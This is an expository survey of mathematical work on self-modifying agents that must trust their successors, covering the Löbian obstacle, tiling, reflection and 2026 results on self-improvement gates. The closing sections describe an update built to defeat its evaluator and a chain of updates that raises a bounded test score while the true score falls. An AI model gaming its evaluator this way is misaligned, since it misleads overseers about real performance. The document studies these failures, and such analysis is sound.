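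## Agents that must prove their successors safe, 2003–2015

No consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove its own soundness. This does little harm in mathematics, because mathematicians can trust a system for reasons not proved within it. A machine that changes its own program only after proving the change is an improvement cannot use such reasons.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine of this kind. Its initial software has two parts. One deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, the designers' knowledge of the environment, and the initial software itself. The software can include axioms about itself without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

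The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof of a "target theorem", which states that switching to that program now has a higher expected utility than leaving the old one running. Utility could be the total reward over the rest of the machine's life, for example. Once the searcher finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which can overwrite everything, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. It may be easy to prove, for instance, that doubling the speed of one part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes.

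Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every switch to a program that the machine has proved better is "globally optimal". The old program might find a better replacement later if left running, so a proof that switching now is better already takes those later replacements into account. The same proof covers any later changes that the new program makes. Schmidhuber concluded that all possible "meta-levels" of the machine collapse into one.

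However, consistent axioms can still be false, especially when they describe the environment. If the axioms place a reward behind the left door when it is behind the right, the machine could prove that it should switch to a program that always opens the left door. A proof guarantees a real improvement only if the axioms are true.

Schmidhuber accepted that the machine would have to ignore improvements it could not prove, and remarked that humans cannot do much without a proof either. But this limitation could exclude the most interesting changes. If the new program will also act on proofs, the machine may have to show that proofs it has not yet seen will lead to good results.

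### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff isolated this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A property "tiles" if an agent has no motive to remove it from itself or its successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask whether the rule of acting only on proofs can tile.

Suppose an agent's goal, G, is that a vault stays locked. The agent reasons in a theory T, which contains Peano arithmetic and a description of the agent's surroundings, and chooses from a finite list of actions. It takes an action b only if T proves

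b → G,

which means that if the agent takes b, the vault stays locked. The agent now considers building a faster successor that has the same goal and follows the same rule.

If the agent could work out exactly what the successor would do, it could check that action directly, but there would then be little reason to build the successor. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, consider agents whose later versions are far more intelligent than they are, and ask how the first agent can still reason about them reliably. The agent in our example has to rely on the successor's rule:

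1. Suppose the successor takes some action b.
2. By its rule, T proves b → G.
3. Therefore b → G is true.
4. Since the successor takes b, the vault stays locked.

To get from line 2 to line 3, the agent needs an instance of T's reflection principle, □(b → G) → (b → G). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves b → G. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs an instance for every action on the list. T would then have to prove b → G for every action, including opening the vault, and the rule would no longer exclude anything. The agent therefore cannot approve the successor by this argument, a failure called the Löbian obstacle.

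The agent already acts on theorems of T, so if it found a proof of b → G itself, it could take b immediately. But it cannot act on knowing only that such a proof exists. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude that A is provable, but not that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already prove that the check will succeed.

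Weaver notes that a simple way to deal with the assistant is to let the machine do whatever a proof of A would permit once it has a proof of □A. This is not enough if the machine proves "A or □A", because it may be unable to prove either part separately. It also doesn't help with a successor that acts on its own, because the first agent then has to approve every proof the successor might find rather than one particular proof.

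Weaver also ruled out a more modest kind of trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked about. It would let a system conclude that A(n) holds for every number n whenever the system proves that it can prove each A(n). Let A(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the system. The system can prove that every A(n) is provable, because there are only two cases. If n does not code such a proof, a calculation shows this, so A(n) is provable. If n does code one, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If the system could then conclude that every A(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

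### Descending trust

An agent can approve a successor by giving it a weaker theory. As in the series described earlier, T₀ is the basic theory, and each Tₙ₊₁ adds the reflection principle for Tₙ. The first agent uses T₃ and builds a successor that uses T₂. The argument above now works because the successor acts on proofs in T₂, and T₃ contains the axiom "if T₂ proves b → G, then b → G" for every action b.

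The successor can build a third agent that uses T₁. The first agent does not have to check this third agent separately, because the successor builds it only if T₂ proves that doing so keeps the vault locked, and T₃ implies that this theorem of T₂ is true. The third agent can build a fourth that uses T₀, but the fourth cannot approve another agent that acts on proofs in T₀.

| Agent | Theory it uses | Theories its successor can use |
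|---|---|---|
| First | T₃ | T₂, T₁ or T₀ |
| Second | T₂ | T₁ or T₀ |
| Third | T₁ | T₀ |
| Fourth | T₀ | none of these |

Each generation can also prove less than the one before. T₃ proves that T₂ is consistent, for example, but T₂ does not. This is strange for a process meant to produce better agents, although a successor with a weaker theory can still be faster or better informed.

Starting with a stronger theory only delays the point at which an agent can no longer approve a successor. An agent that uses T_ω, which combines all the finite stages, can approve a successor that uses T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and that successor can have up to a million generations of descendants. But the first agent has to pick some finite stage for its successor. Starting much further along Cantor's ordinals doesn't remove the limit, because every non-empty set of ordinals has a least member, so every descending sequence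 of ordinals is finite.

Russell's orders put a similar restriction on what a statement can cover. A proposition about all first-order propositions belongs to the second order, just as an agent that trusts all proofs in T₂ needs T₃. The restriction burdened Russell less because he could always move up an order when he needed to talk about everything below. Each new generation of agents has to move down to a lower theory, so the designer must decide at the start how many generations there can be.

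### Trust without a last level

The 2013 draft also contained two constructions that avoid this descent. According to Weaver, each gives an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next, and their deductive power never falls below a fixed level. He called the constructions clever but said they had "a nonstandard flavor", which he thought was probably unavoidable.

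One of them, due to Herreshoff, relies on a statement that is true but unprovable. In a simplified version, let ψ(n) be the statement that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). Let the theory Sₙ consist of Peano arithmetic and, for every sentence A, the axiom

ψ(n) → (if Sₙ₊₁ proves A, then A).

The diagonal lemma lets the theories refer to one another in this way. If ZF is consistent, then for any particular n a calculation confirms ψ(n), so Sₙ proves every instance of the reflection principle for Sₙ₊₁. An agent using S₀ can therefore approve one using S₁, which can approve one using S₂, and so on forever.

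To see that S₀ is consistent, suppose first that ZF is inconsistent, and let m be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in it. Then ψ(m) is false, so the extra axioms of Sₘ are empty and Sₘ is no stronger than Peano arithmetic. Sₘ₋₁ adds only that Sₘ is sound, and so on back to S₀. All these theories are sound, as in the earlier series. This argument can be carried out in ZF, so ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent. Now suppose that S₀ is inconsistent. ZF could prove this, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. Hence, if ZF is consistent, so is S₀.

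However, these theories are not sound. By an argument much like the proof of Gödel's second theorem, every Sₙ proves that ZF contains a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, this theorem is false. The agents can trust one another only because their theories imply that the sequence of trust ends at a number no calculation will ever reach. The false theorem can affect what an agent does, even one that only has to guard a vault.

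### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky described the danger in a 2013 note, *The procrastination paradox*. Suppose someone must eventually press a button, and it does not matter when. Each agent in an endless sequence gets one turn, when it can press the button or leave it to the next agent. It prefers to leave it, but can do so only if it proves that someone will press the button later.

An agent that trusts its successor's proofs can reason as follows:

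1. Suppose I leave the button.
2. The next agent will either press it or leave it.
3. If the next agent presses it, someone has pressed the button.
4. If the next agent leaves it, that agent has proved that someone will press it later.
5. Whatever the next agent proves is true, so someone will press it later.
6. In either case, someone will press the button after my turn.

The agent therefore does not press the button. Every later agent in the sequence can make the same argument about its own successor, so no agent ever presses it.

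This would not be surprising if all the agents used one theory containing its own reflection principle, because Löb's theorem shows that such a theory proves everything. But the argument also works in the consistent theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, because each Sₙ proves that the next agent's theorems are true, which is all that line 5 requires. The theories also imply that some agent's number, m, codes a contradiction in ZF. That agent could not use the argument to justify leaving the button unpressed, so it would have to press it. But if ZF is consistent, no such agent exists.

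No agent can discover the mistake by waiting, since someone could still press the button later. The system U, which falsely assumes that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, has the same defect, but in the button case the false theorem makes an agent skip a task it was supposed to make sure got done.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) studied agents that are part of their environment and treat their own future versions as ordinary parts of it. In their logical model, naive designs have rules for trusting proofs that are either so loose that an agent can put off an important task forever, as with the button, or so strict that it can't justify even obviously safe changes to itself, as with the Löbian obstacle. Loosening the rules isn't enough to fix the model, because the procrastinating agents already approve every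 successor.

### Levels with a variable

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, came up with the other construction in the 2013 draft, parametric polymorphism. It replaces the fixed level of each theory with a variable. Fallenstein later developed a related method, model polymorphism, with Ramana Kumar of the University of Cambridge.

In outline, let L(t) be the assumption that there are at least t levels of trust. L(t + 1) implies that whatever the system proves from L(t) is true, at least for the statements the agent cares about. The agent takes an action only if it proves, for every t, that L(t) implies the action keeps the vault locked for the next t steps.

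Suppose the agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule. If t is 0, it has nothing to prove, because there are no steps. If t is 10, it first checks that the vault stays locked during the one step it takes to build the successor. The successor acts only if it has proved, for every number of levels, that its action is safe for that many steps. This includes a proof from L(9) that the vault stays locked for nine more steps. Because the first agent assumes L(10), it can conclude that the vault does stay locked for those nine steps, and so for all ten. The same argument works for any other t.

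Both agents follow the same rule, and the successor can build another agent in the same way, so this kind of trust can extend through any number of successors. The variable serves much the same purpose as the level variables in Lean, or as Whitehead and Russell's habit of writing "2" without its type.

This method also blocks the procrastination paradox. The agents cannot use it for the goal that someone eventually presses the button, because at t = 0 they would have to prove this with no levels of trust left. They can use it for goals of avoiding something at every step, such as keeping a vault locked or not letting a stated deadline pass with the button unpressed. The designer therefore has to replace "eventually" with a time limit. The safety guarantee also depends on L(t) being true for every t, which the agents assume but do not prove.

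In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version of this in the proof assistant HOL4. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes HOL, or higher-order logic, as the basis of a popular family of proof assistants derived from Church's type theory. Kumar and his collaborators had already used HOL4 to define provability in HOL and the notion of a model of HOL, meaning a domain in which its axioms are true.

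Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that there is a large cardinal, an infinite size that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove to exist, and used it to construct a model of HOL inside HOL. Everything HOL proves is true in that model. They then showed how to ensure that a statement means the same thing inside the model as outside it, so if HOL proves the statement, it is true. This guarantee does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because its proof uses the large cardinal assumption, which HOL does not include. It therefore covers proofs in HOL but not all proofs that use the assumption.

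One large cardinal thus provides one level of trust. For model polymorphism, Fallenstein and Kumar assumed an infinite hierarchy of them. People who already accept large cardinals may find this a modest assumption, but it is odd for the safety of a machine guarding a vault to depend on which infinite sets exist. The implementation shows that the reflection step works when a computer checks every detail, but not that anyone could describe a real environment in HOL well enough for an agent to act on the proofs.

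### Weaver's assertibility logic

Weaver gave up the inference from "provable" to "true" and used a weaker notion, assertibility. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. His system has the principle that if A, then A is assertible, but not the converse. It also does not assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible.

A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why he left out these principles. Suppose L. By the first principle, L is assertible, but L implies that it is not, so we can conclude "not L". If we could also infer L from "L is assertible", then "not L" would imply that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so we would have a contradiction. Without the converse principle, the argument stops at "not L". Assuming that L must be either assertible or not would let us prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

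Weaver's system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. He proposed that whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" should permit it too. Under this rule, the machine with the assistant can act on the report that A is provable. The rule also handles "A or □A", because "A is assertible" follows from either part.

Weaver proved that if the arithmetic he started from is sound, his system never proves a false arithmetical sentence. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, that it is assertible that the sentence is assertible, and so on. He needed soundness for this, not just consistency. If he had started from the unsound system U, his system would not prove 0 = 1, but it would prove that 0 = 1 is assertible. An agent that followed his rule would treat this as a proof of 0 = 1.

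A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve. If the successor proves that its action makes G assertible, the first agent can conclude only that it is assertible that G is assertible. This adds one layer for each generation. One solution is to forbid the successor to act, so that it only proves theorems for the first agent. Weaver also gave a solution for successors that do act, in which the first agent needs κ₁ layers of assertibility, the second κ₂, the third κ₃ and so on, with

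κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

No whole numbers satisfy all these equations, because the numbers would have to decrease forever. But a proof can use only finitely many of the equations, and any finite number of them can be true together, so adding them causes no contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number.

The agents in this scheme have to prove only that the goal is assertible many times over, not that it will come about. The procrastination paradox shows why this is a serious concession. Each agent could prove that leaving the button to its successor makes "someone presses the button" assertible the required number of times. All of them could then leave it unpressed without having proved anything false about the button. Weaver doubted that the problem of delegated action, as it was then posed, had any standard solution.

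In MIRI's 2018 account of its research, Soares wrote that he had stumbled across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else. In a footnote, he promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", and added that he was not putting much time into writing papers. The account does not describe the solution or state its assumptions, so other researchers cannot use it to check the claim.

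### Cooperation between programs

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Levine describes a program called FairBot, which reads its opponent's code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by the following argument. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, each program will find the proof it needs and cooperate, so Peano arithmetic proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem it therefore proves P, and both programs cooperate. Mihály Bárász, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and others published this result in 2014, and also showed that FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only truths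 about what the programs do. FairBot may have to search forever, but Andrew Critch found a version that considers only proofs up to a certain length and still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalized this bounded theory in Lean. The vault-guarding agent needed □(b → G) → (b → G) for actions that nobody had shown to be safe, whereas here □P → P follows from how the two programs work.

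## Probabilistic and bounded forms of self-trust, 2013–2026

Löb's theorem is about proof, but an agent can also act on probabilities. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong observed that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recount in *Understanding Trust* (2025). One reason is that small doubts add up. Löb's argument needs to infer □B from □A and □(A → B). If □ means "has a probability of at least 90 percent", this step fails, because A and A → B can each have a probability of 90 percent while B has only 80 percent. Armstrong's observation removed an obstacle but did not show that an agent using probabilities would trust its successors.

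### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

By Tarski's theorem, a consistent system with enough arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced that such a language can contain its own "subjective probability" function, a result of Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. They relaxed Tarski's requirements by assigning sentences probabilities instead of truth values and by giving the system access to these probabilities only to within an arbitrarily small margin of error.

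Their function P assigns each sentence a number from 0 to 1. It is coherent, which means that theorems get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(A) is always the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). The language also has a symbol for P, so some of its sentences are about P itself. The reflection principle for P is that, for any fractions a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

If A has a probability of 0.7, for example, P is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71.

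The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) < ½", or informally, "my probability is below one half". We can find P(H) by elimination:

1. Suppose P(H) is below ½, say 0.3. Then P is certain that P(H) lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so it is certain of H. But then P(H) is 1, not 0.3.
2. Suppose P(H) is above ½, say 0.8. Then P is certain that P(H) lies between 0.7 and 0.9, so it is certain that H is false. But then P(H) is 0, not 0.8.
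3. Only ½ remains.

P(H) can equal ½ only because P does not assign probability 1 to that value. If it did, it would also assign probability 1 to H being false, and P(H) would be 0. The reflection principle avoids this by using < rather than ≤. With ≤, we could set both a and b to ½, and P would have to assign probability 1 to P(H) being exactly ½. With <, P assigns probability 1 to P(H) lying between 0.49 and 0.51, and also to its lying between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But it assigns probability ½ to P(H) being very slightly below ½, and the other ½ to its being exactly ½ or very slightly above.

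Christiano and his colleagues proved that such a function exists. For any coherent P, there are coherent functions that are certain of all the correct bounds on P's values, and a fixed-point theorem implies that some P is certain of all the correct bounds on its own values. The proof gives no way to compute this P. Christiano had brought the idea to a week-long workshop, where the group spent most of its time showing that successive versions failed. A reader later noticed that the main theorem in the published draft was trivial as stated, because a missing prime mark excluded sentences that mention P. The proof did cover those sentences.

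The group also hoped to bring back a form of unrestricted comprehension. For every condition there would be a set S such that the probability that x belongs to S equals the probability that x meets the condition. Russell's set would then be as likely to belong to itself as not, so that probability would be ½. MIRI promised a further paper on set theory, but this idea was much less developed than the rest, and the group knew that it might fail.

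### Limits of probabilistic reflection

We have stated the reflection principle from outside the system. An agent that relies on P would presumably like to believe the principle too, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that it cannot. Let R be the statement, in the system's own language, that P is coherent and satisfies the reflection principle for all sentences. If P satisfies the principle, it must give R a probability of zero.

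A variant of H shows why. Let K be equivalent to "P(K) < 0.99". By the same elimination as before, P(K) is 0.99. But R implies that K is false, because if P(K) were below 0.99, R would make P assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to K, which is a contradiction. Since P assigns only 0.01 to K being false, it can assign at most 0.01 to R. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 lowers this limit to 0.001, and values closer to 1 bring it arbitrarily close to 0, so P(R) is 0. This result ended a plan to start with a small probability for R and increase the system's trust in itself by repeatedly assuming R.

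*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that every coherent, reflective P gives zero probability to the theories in which the whole numbers are only the ordinary ones, a second result, which it credits to Fallenstein. P instead gives probability 1 to theories with extra numbers, like those of the unsound system U. The argument uses a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) were below 1, P would be certain of G, which would make P(G) equal to 1, so P(G) must be 1. P is therefore certain that P(G) is below 1, but also that it is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. No ordinary number is below 1 and above all of these. The argument assumes that if P is certain of each of infinitely many statements, it is certain that all of them are true together. Without that assumption, a version of the reflection principle is compatible with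 ordinary numbers.

A similar result holds for agents that use proofs. Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about endless sequences of theories that extend Peano arithmetic. If each theory proves that the next is sound, all of them are true only in domains that contain extra numbers beyond the natural numbers. Weaver had suspected that something like this was unavoidable, and he was right about sequences of this kind.

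Philosophers have worked on the same problem without agents in mind. In *How to express self-referential probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth, in which some sentences are neither true nor false. Some self-referential sentences then get only a range of probabilities. For example, we might be able to say only that a sentence's probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive. This avoids extra numbers but leaves us able to say very little about such sentences. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) adapts arguments from the theory of truth to probability and describes its technical results as basic groundwork.

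### Reflective oracles

If two programs each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) replaces simulation with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. Each question is whether a program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number p. M can toss coins and consult the same oracle. If M always finishes, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is greater than p and no when it is smaller. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

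A program can try to contradict the oracle by asking whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above ½, then outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the probability were above ½, the oracle would have to say yes, and the program would output 0. If it were below ½, the oracle would have to say no, and the program would output 1. The probability must therefore be exactly ½, where the oracle can say yes half the time. The oracle can answer randomly only at such thresholds, and *Reflective Oracles* proves that an oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once.

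Games produce the same kind of circle. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if they match and the second if they differ. Each asks the oracle what the other will probably do. If the first were more likely to show heads, the second would show tails, and the first would then want to show tails too. Similar reasoning rules out every case except both players showing heads exactly half the time, which is the game's standard solution.

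A learning agent usually starts with a range of hypotheses about its environment, and it can learn the truth only if it gives the truth some initial probability, called a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange if the environment contains other agents that learn in the same way, because the hypotheses have to describe agents that reason about all the hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves the problem by allowing every environment that a program with a reflective oracle can simulate. A program with the oracle can also compute the best policy for an agent with these hypotheses, so the hypotheses already include environments containing other such agents.

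Two works from 2025 develop this solution. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* shows that players with a grain of truth eventually settle close to an equilibrium, where nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone. Some reflective oracles are also limit-computable, which means that a program can revise its guess at each answer until it stops changing, though we may never know when it has stopped. But all the players must use the same oracle. According to the paper, this assumption is hard to justify, though it might be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind.

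*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers agents that predict the whole universe, including themselves. They use a "reflective universal inductor", which weighs all the universes that a certain class of programs can describe. Those programs can query the inductor too, so some of the universes contain agents that use it. The paper proves that such inductors exist.

Reflective oracles do not solve the procrastination paradox. Suppose each agent in the endless sequence presses the button only if the oracle is less than certain that a later agent will press it. If the oracle were less than certain that someone presses it on or after a given turn, it would also be less than certain about the turns after that. The agent at that turn would then press the button, making a press certain. So the oracle must be certain at every turn. But *Reflective oracles and the procrastination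 paradox* points out that nothing requires any agent to press the button. Each agent's certainty depends only on the certainty about the next turn, and the chain never reaches a press. Christiano's probabilistic logic also fails on this problem, though the proof is different.

Reflective oracles also make trust too easy, because an agent can simply look up what its successor will do.

### Logical induction

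In 2016 Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch, Soares and two other researchers proposed a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences before anyone has proved or disproved them. It gives up the requirement that the probabilities be coherent from the start. A logical inductor assigns each sentence a price, which can change from day to day while a slow process publishes theorems. A share in a true sentence pays $1. The inductor must set its prices so that, as Levine puts the condition, no trader that runs in polynomial time and takes bounded risks can make unbounded profits. (Polynomial time is a standard limit on how fast a computation's running time may grow.)

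If the inductor kept pricing a long series of sentences of the form "the nth digit of π is 7", for large n, at 30 cents each, a trader could sell all of them and pay out $1 on only about one in ten. To prevent this, the prices must approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to work out the digits. The usual betting argument for the laws of probability is that a rational person must not accept a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose. This argument assumes that the bookmaker knows all the logical consequences of what the person knows. Demski and colleagues explain that logical induction drops this assumption and excludes only losses that are easy enough to exploit.

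An inductor's later prices take into account proofs that it has not yet seen, so it can trust them without knowing what they will be. Roughly, for a sentence A and a threshold p,

today's price of "A, and A's later price is above p" ≥ p × today's price of "A's later price is above p".

The inductor's current probability for A, conditional on its later probability for A being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9. This resembles the reflection principle □A → A, with a high later probability in place of a proof. The inequality holds only approximately, and the errors vanish only in the long run. The exact theorem also blurs the threshold (0.9 here), because an inductor that knew its probabilities exactly would have the same trouble with the sentence "my probability is below one half" as Christiano's system.

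The guarantee does little to constrain what an inductor believes on any particular day. As Demski and colleagues point out, its early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not had time to make them coherent. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, and an agent choosing whether to modify itself needs a decision rule as well.

### Tiling with expected utility

*Understanding Trust* examines when an agent that maximizes expected utility has a motive to modify itself. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Roughly, they take the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

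The standard illustration is a coin toss by Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Someone who has seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), so an updateless agent pays. Agents that follow more common decision theories would want to commit themselves to paying before the toss, which gives them a reason to change their own programs.

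A policy specifies an action for every observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which force the agent to make particular choices later. To find a policy's effective policy, we replace each self-modification with an action that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged, and write the forced choices directly into the policy. For example, if the original policy has a robot rewire itself with a soldering iron, the effective policy has it pretend to do so and later make the choices the rewiring would have forced.

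Policy fairness is the assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. It rules out environments that reward or punish agents for how they think. For example, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++.

One version of updateless decision theory, called UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. Its tiling theorem has a very short proof:

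1. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification, and let π′ be its effective policy.
2. π′ contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy.
3. π and π′ therefore have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Hence no policy with self-modification is better than every policy without it.

The agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". A single calculation determines everything the agent will ever do, so no earlier version of the agent has to trust a later one. Powerful agents could not realistically plan this way, because they have to do new thinking in new situations.

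The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, so it relies on choices it has not yet made and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its other choice is red, green is worth $1 on average and red is worth $4.50. It presses red, though pressing green both times would earn more. It therefore has a reason to modify itself, because an action that pressed green now and forced it to press green later would be worth $10.

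The assumption of policy coordination excludes these traps. It requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action it recommends also looks at least as good as the agent's own action in that situation. The button example violates this because "always green" is the better policy, but green looks like the worse action.

If both fairness and coordination hold, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did prefer one in some situation, its policy would contain that action. By fairness, its effective policy is just as good overall, so by coordination the effective policy's action in that situation must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action is not a self-modification, which contradicts the strict preference.

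Demski and colleagues complain that this theorem barely explains trust. They write that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". The assumption includes nearly everything they wanted to derive from the agent's decision procedure.

Their third theorem replaces policy coordination with more specific assumptions. The agent knows that all its choices follow UDT 1.0, but not which actions it will choose. Each self-modification can change only one other choice and cannot force a further self-modification. If the agent would have made the forced choice anyway, the self-modification has the same value as its harmless imitation. The agent also expects the action its rule picks to be at least as good as the best one available, and the best action is the same whether the agent considers it alone or together with its other choice.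 The proof then shows that leaving the later choice to the rule is at least as good as forcing it.

This is closer to real trust, because the agent reasons about its rule without predicting its actions. But the agent has to know how good its next choice will be before it knows what that choice is. The paper compares this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it. The agent also has to estimate its own estimates. Christiano's framework could make such reasoning consistent, but nobody could run it on a real computer.

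Demski and his co-authors call all three theorems mathematical sketches. They hope to replace the idealized agent with one based on logical induction, but an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's are nearly arbitrary. They want such an agent to use what it later works out whenever that would help, and they can describe this for ordinary evidence. For example, Omega's coin may be biased, and you may see some practice tosses first. If Omega asks only what you would do after those tosses, you should estimate the bias from them and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the tosses you might have seen, you should ignore them and pay. But it is not yet clear what would count as an observation when the agent reaches conclusions by thinking.

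### A theorem about certifying improvements

Many current AI agents evaluate changes to themselves. One program proposes an update, and another, such as a set of tests or an automated reviewer, accepts or rejects it. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) call the second program a gate and ask whether any gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

They use a deliberately simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. An update from p to q is an improvement if q has the higher score. A gate V takes p and q and must always halt with a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. No gate is both:

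1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs V on p and q itself. It outputs 0 if V accepts the update and 1 if V rejects it.
3. If V accepts, q scores 0, so V has accepted something that is not an improvement.
4. If V rejects, q scores 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

Like the Gödel machine's software, q can refer to its own text. This is another diagonal argument, and Moser and colleagues claim no new techniques. They say that for a gate by itself, the theorem nearly restates Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit update that defeats a given gate, which captures in simple form the worry that an AI system could learn to exploit its evaluator.

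A second theorem shows that, in general, no searcher can find an improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one, even though this is a weaker task than judging every update. This holds even if the searcher can read the program that produces the list, because that program can adapt its proposals to the searcher. Random verdicts don't help either. If a gate always halts and errs at most a third of the time, an ordinary program can simulate all its coin tosses and take the more likely verdict, which would give a perfect gate, and that is impossible. Hiding the gate doesn't remove the bad update, though it may keep a proposer from finding it.

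Moser and colleagues note that the theorems do not cover gates that consult people. Human oversight therefore remains possible in principle, but the theorems give no reason to think that people would judge correctly.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate, but it must miss infinitely many improvements. To prove that q improves on p, it may have to prove that p runs forever, and no formal system can prove every true statement of that kind.

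### Testing instead of proof

Guarantees become possible again if the gate limits its tests. Suppose it runs each program for at most T steps and considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit on producing each one. It can then try them all, and Moser and colleagues prove that it will find an improvement if there is one among them. The program q from the theorem no longer rules out a guarantee, because q would have to run the gate to do the opposite of what it decides. That takes more than T steps, so q runs out of time and scores 0.

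However, this guarantee covers only the bounded score, which counts success within T steps. Moser and his co-authors construct a chain of updates in which that score rises each time while the true score falls. With six tasks, it goes as follows:

| Program | Solved within the limit | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
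| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and ruins another. The gate never detects the loss, because the ruined task was already too slow to count. No program in the chain refers to itself or to the gate, so blocking the diagonal argument doesn't prevent this failure.

Systems that now improve their own code rely on tests. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, report that researchers have abandoned the Gödel machine's proofs for statistical estimates. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 can rewrite the code that directs a language model's work, and it keeps an archive of earlier agents. It measures progress by external benchmarks and human-designed criteria. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well an agent's descendants will perform, since a change that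 scores poorly now may lead to better ones later. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only within limited periods, to keep the measure of progress stable.

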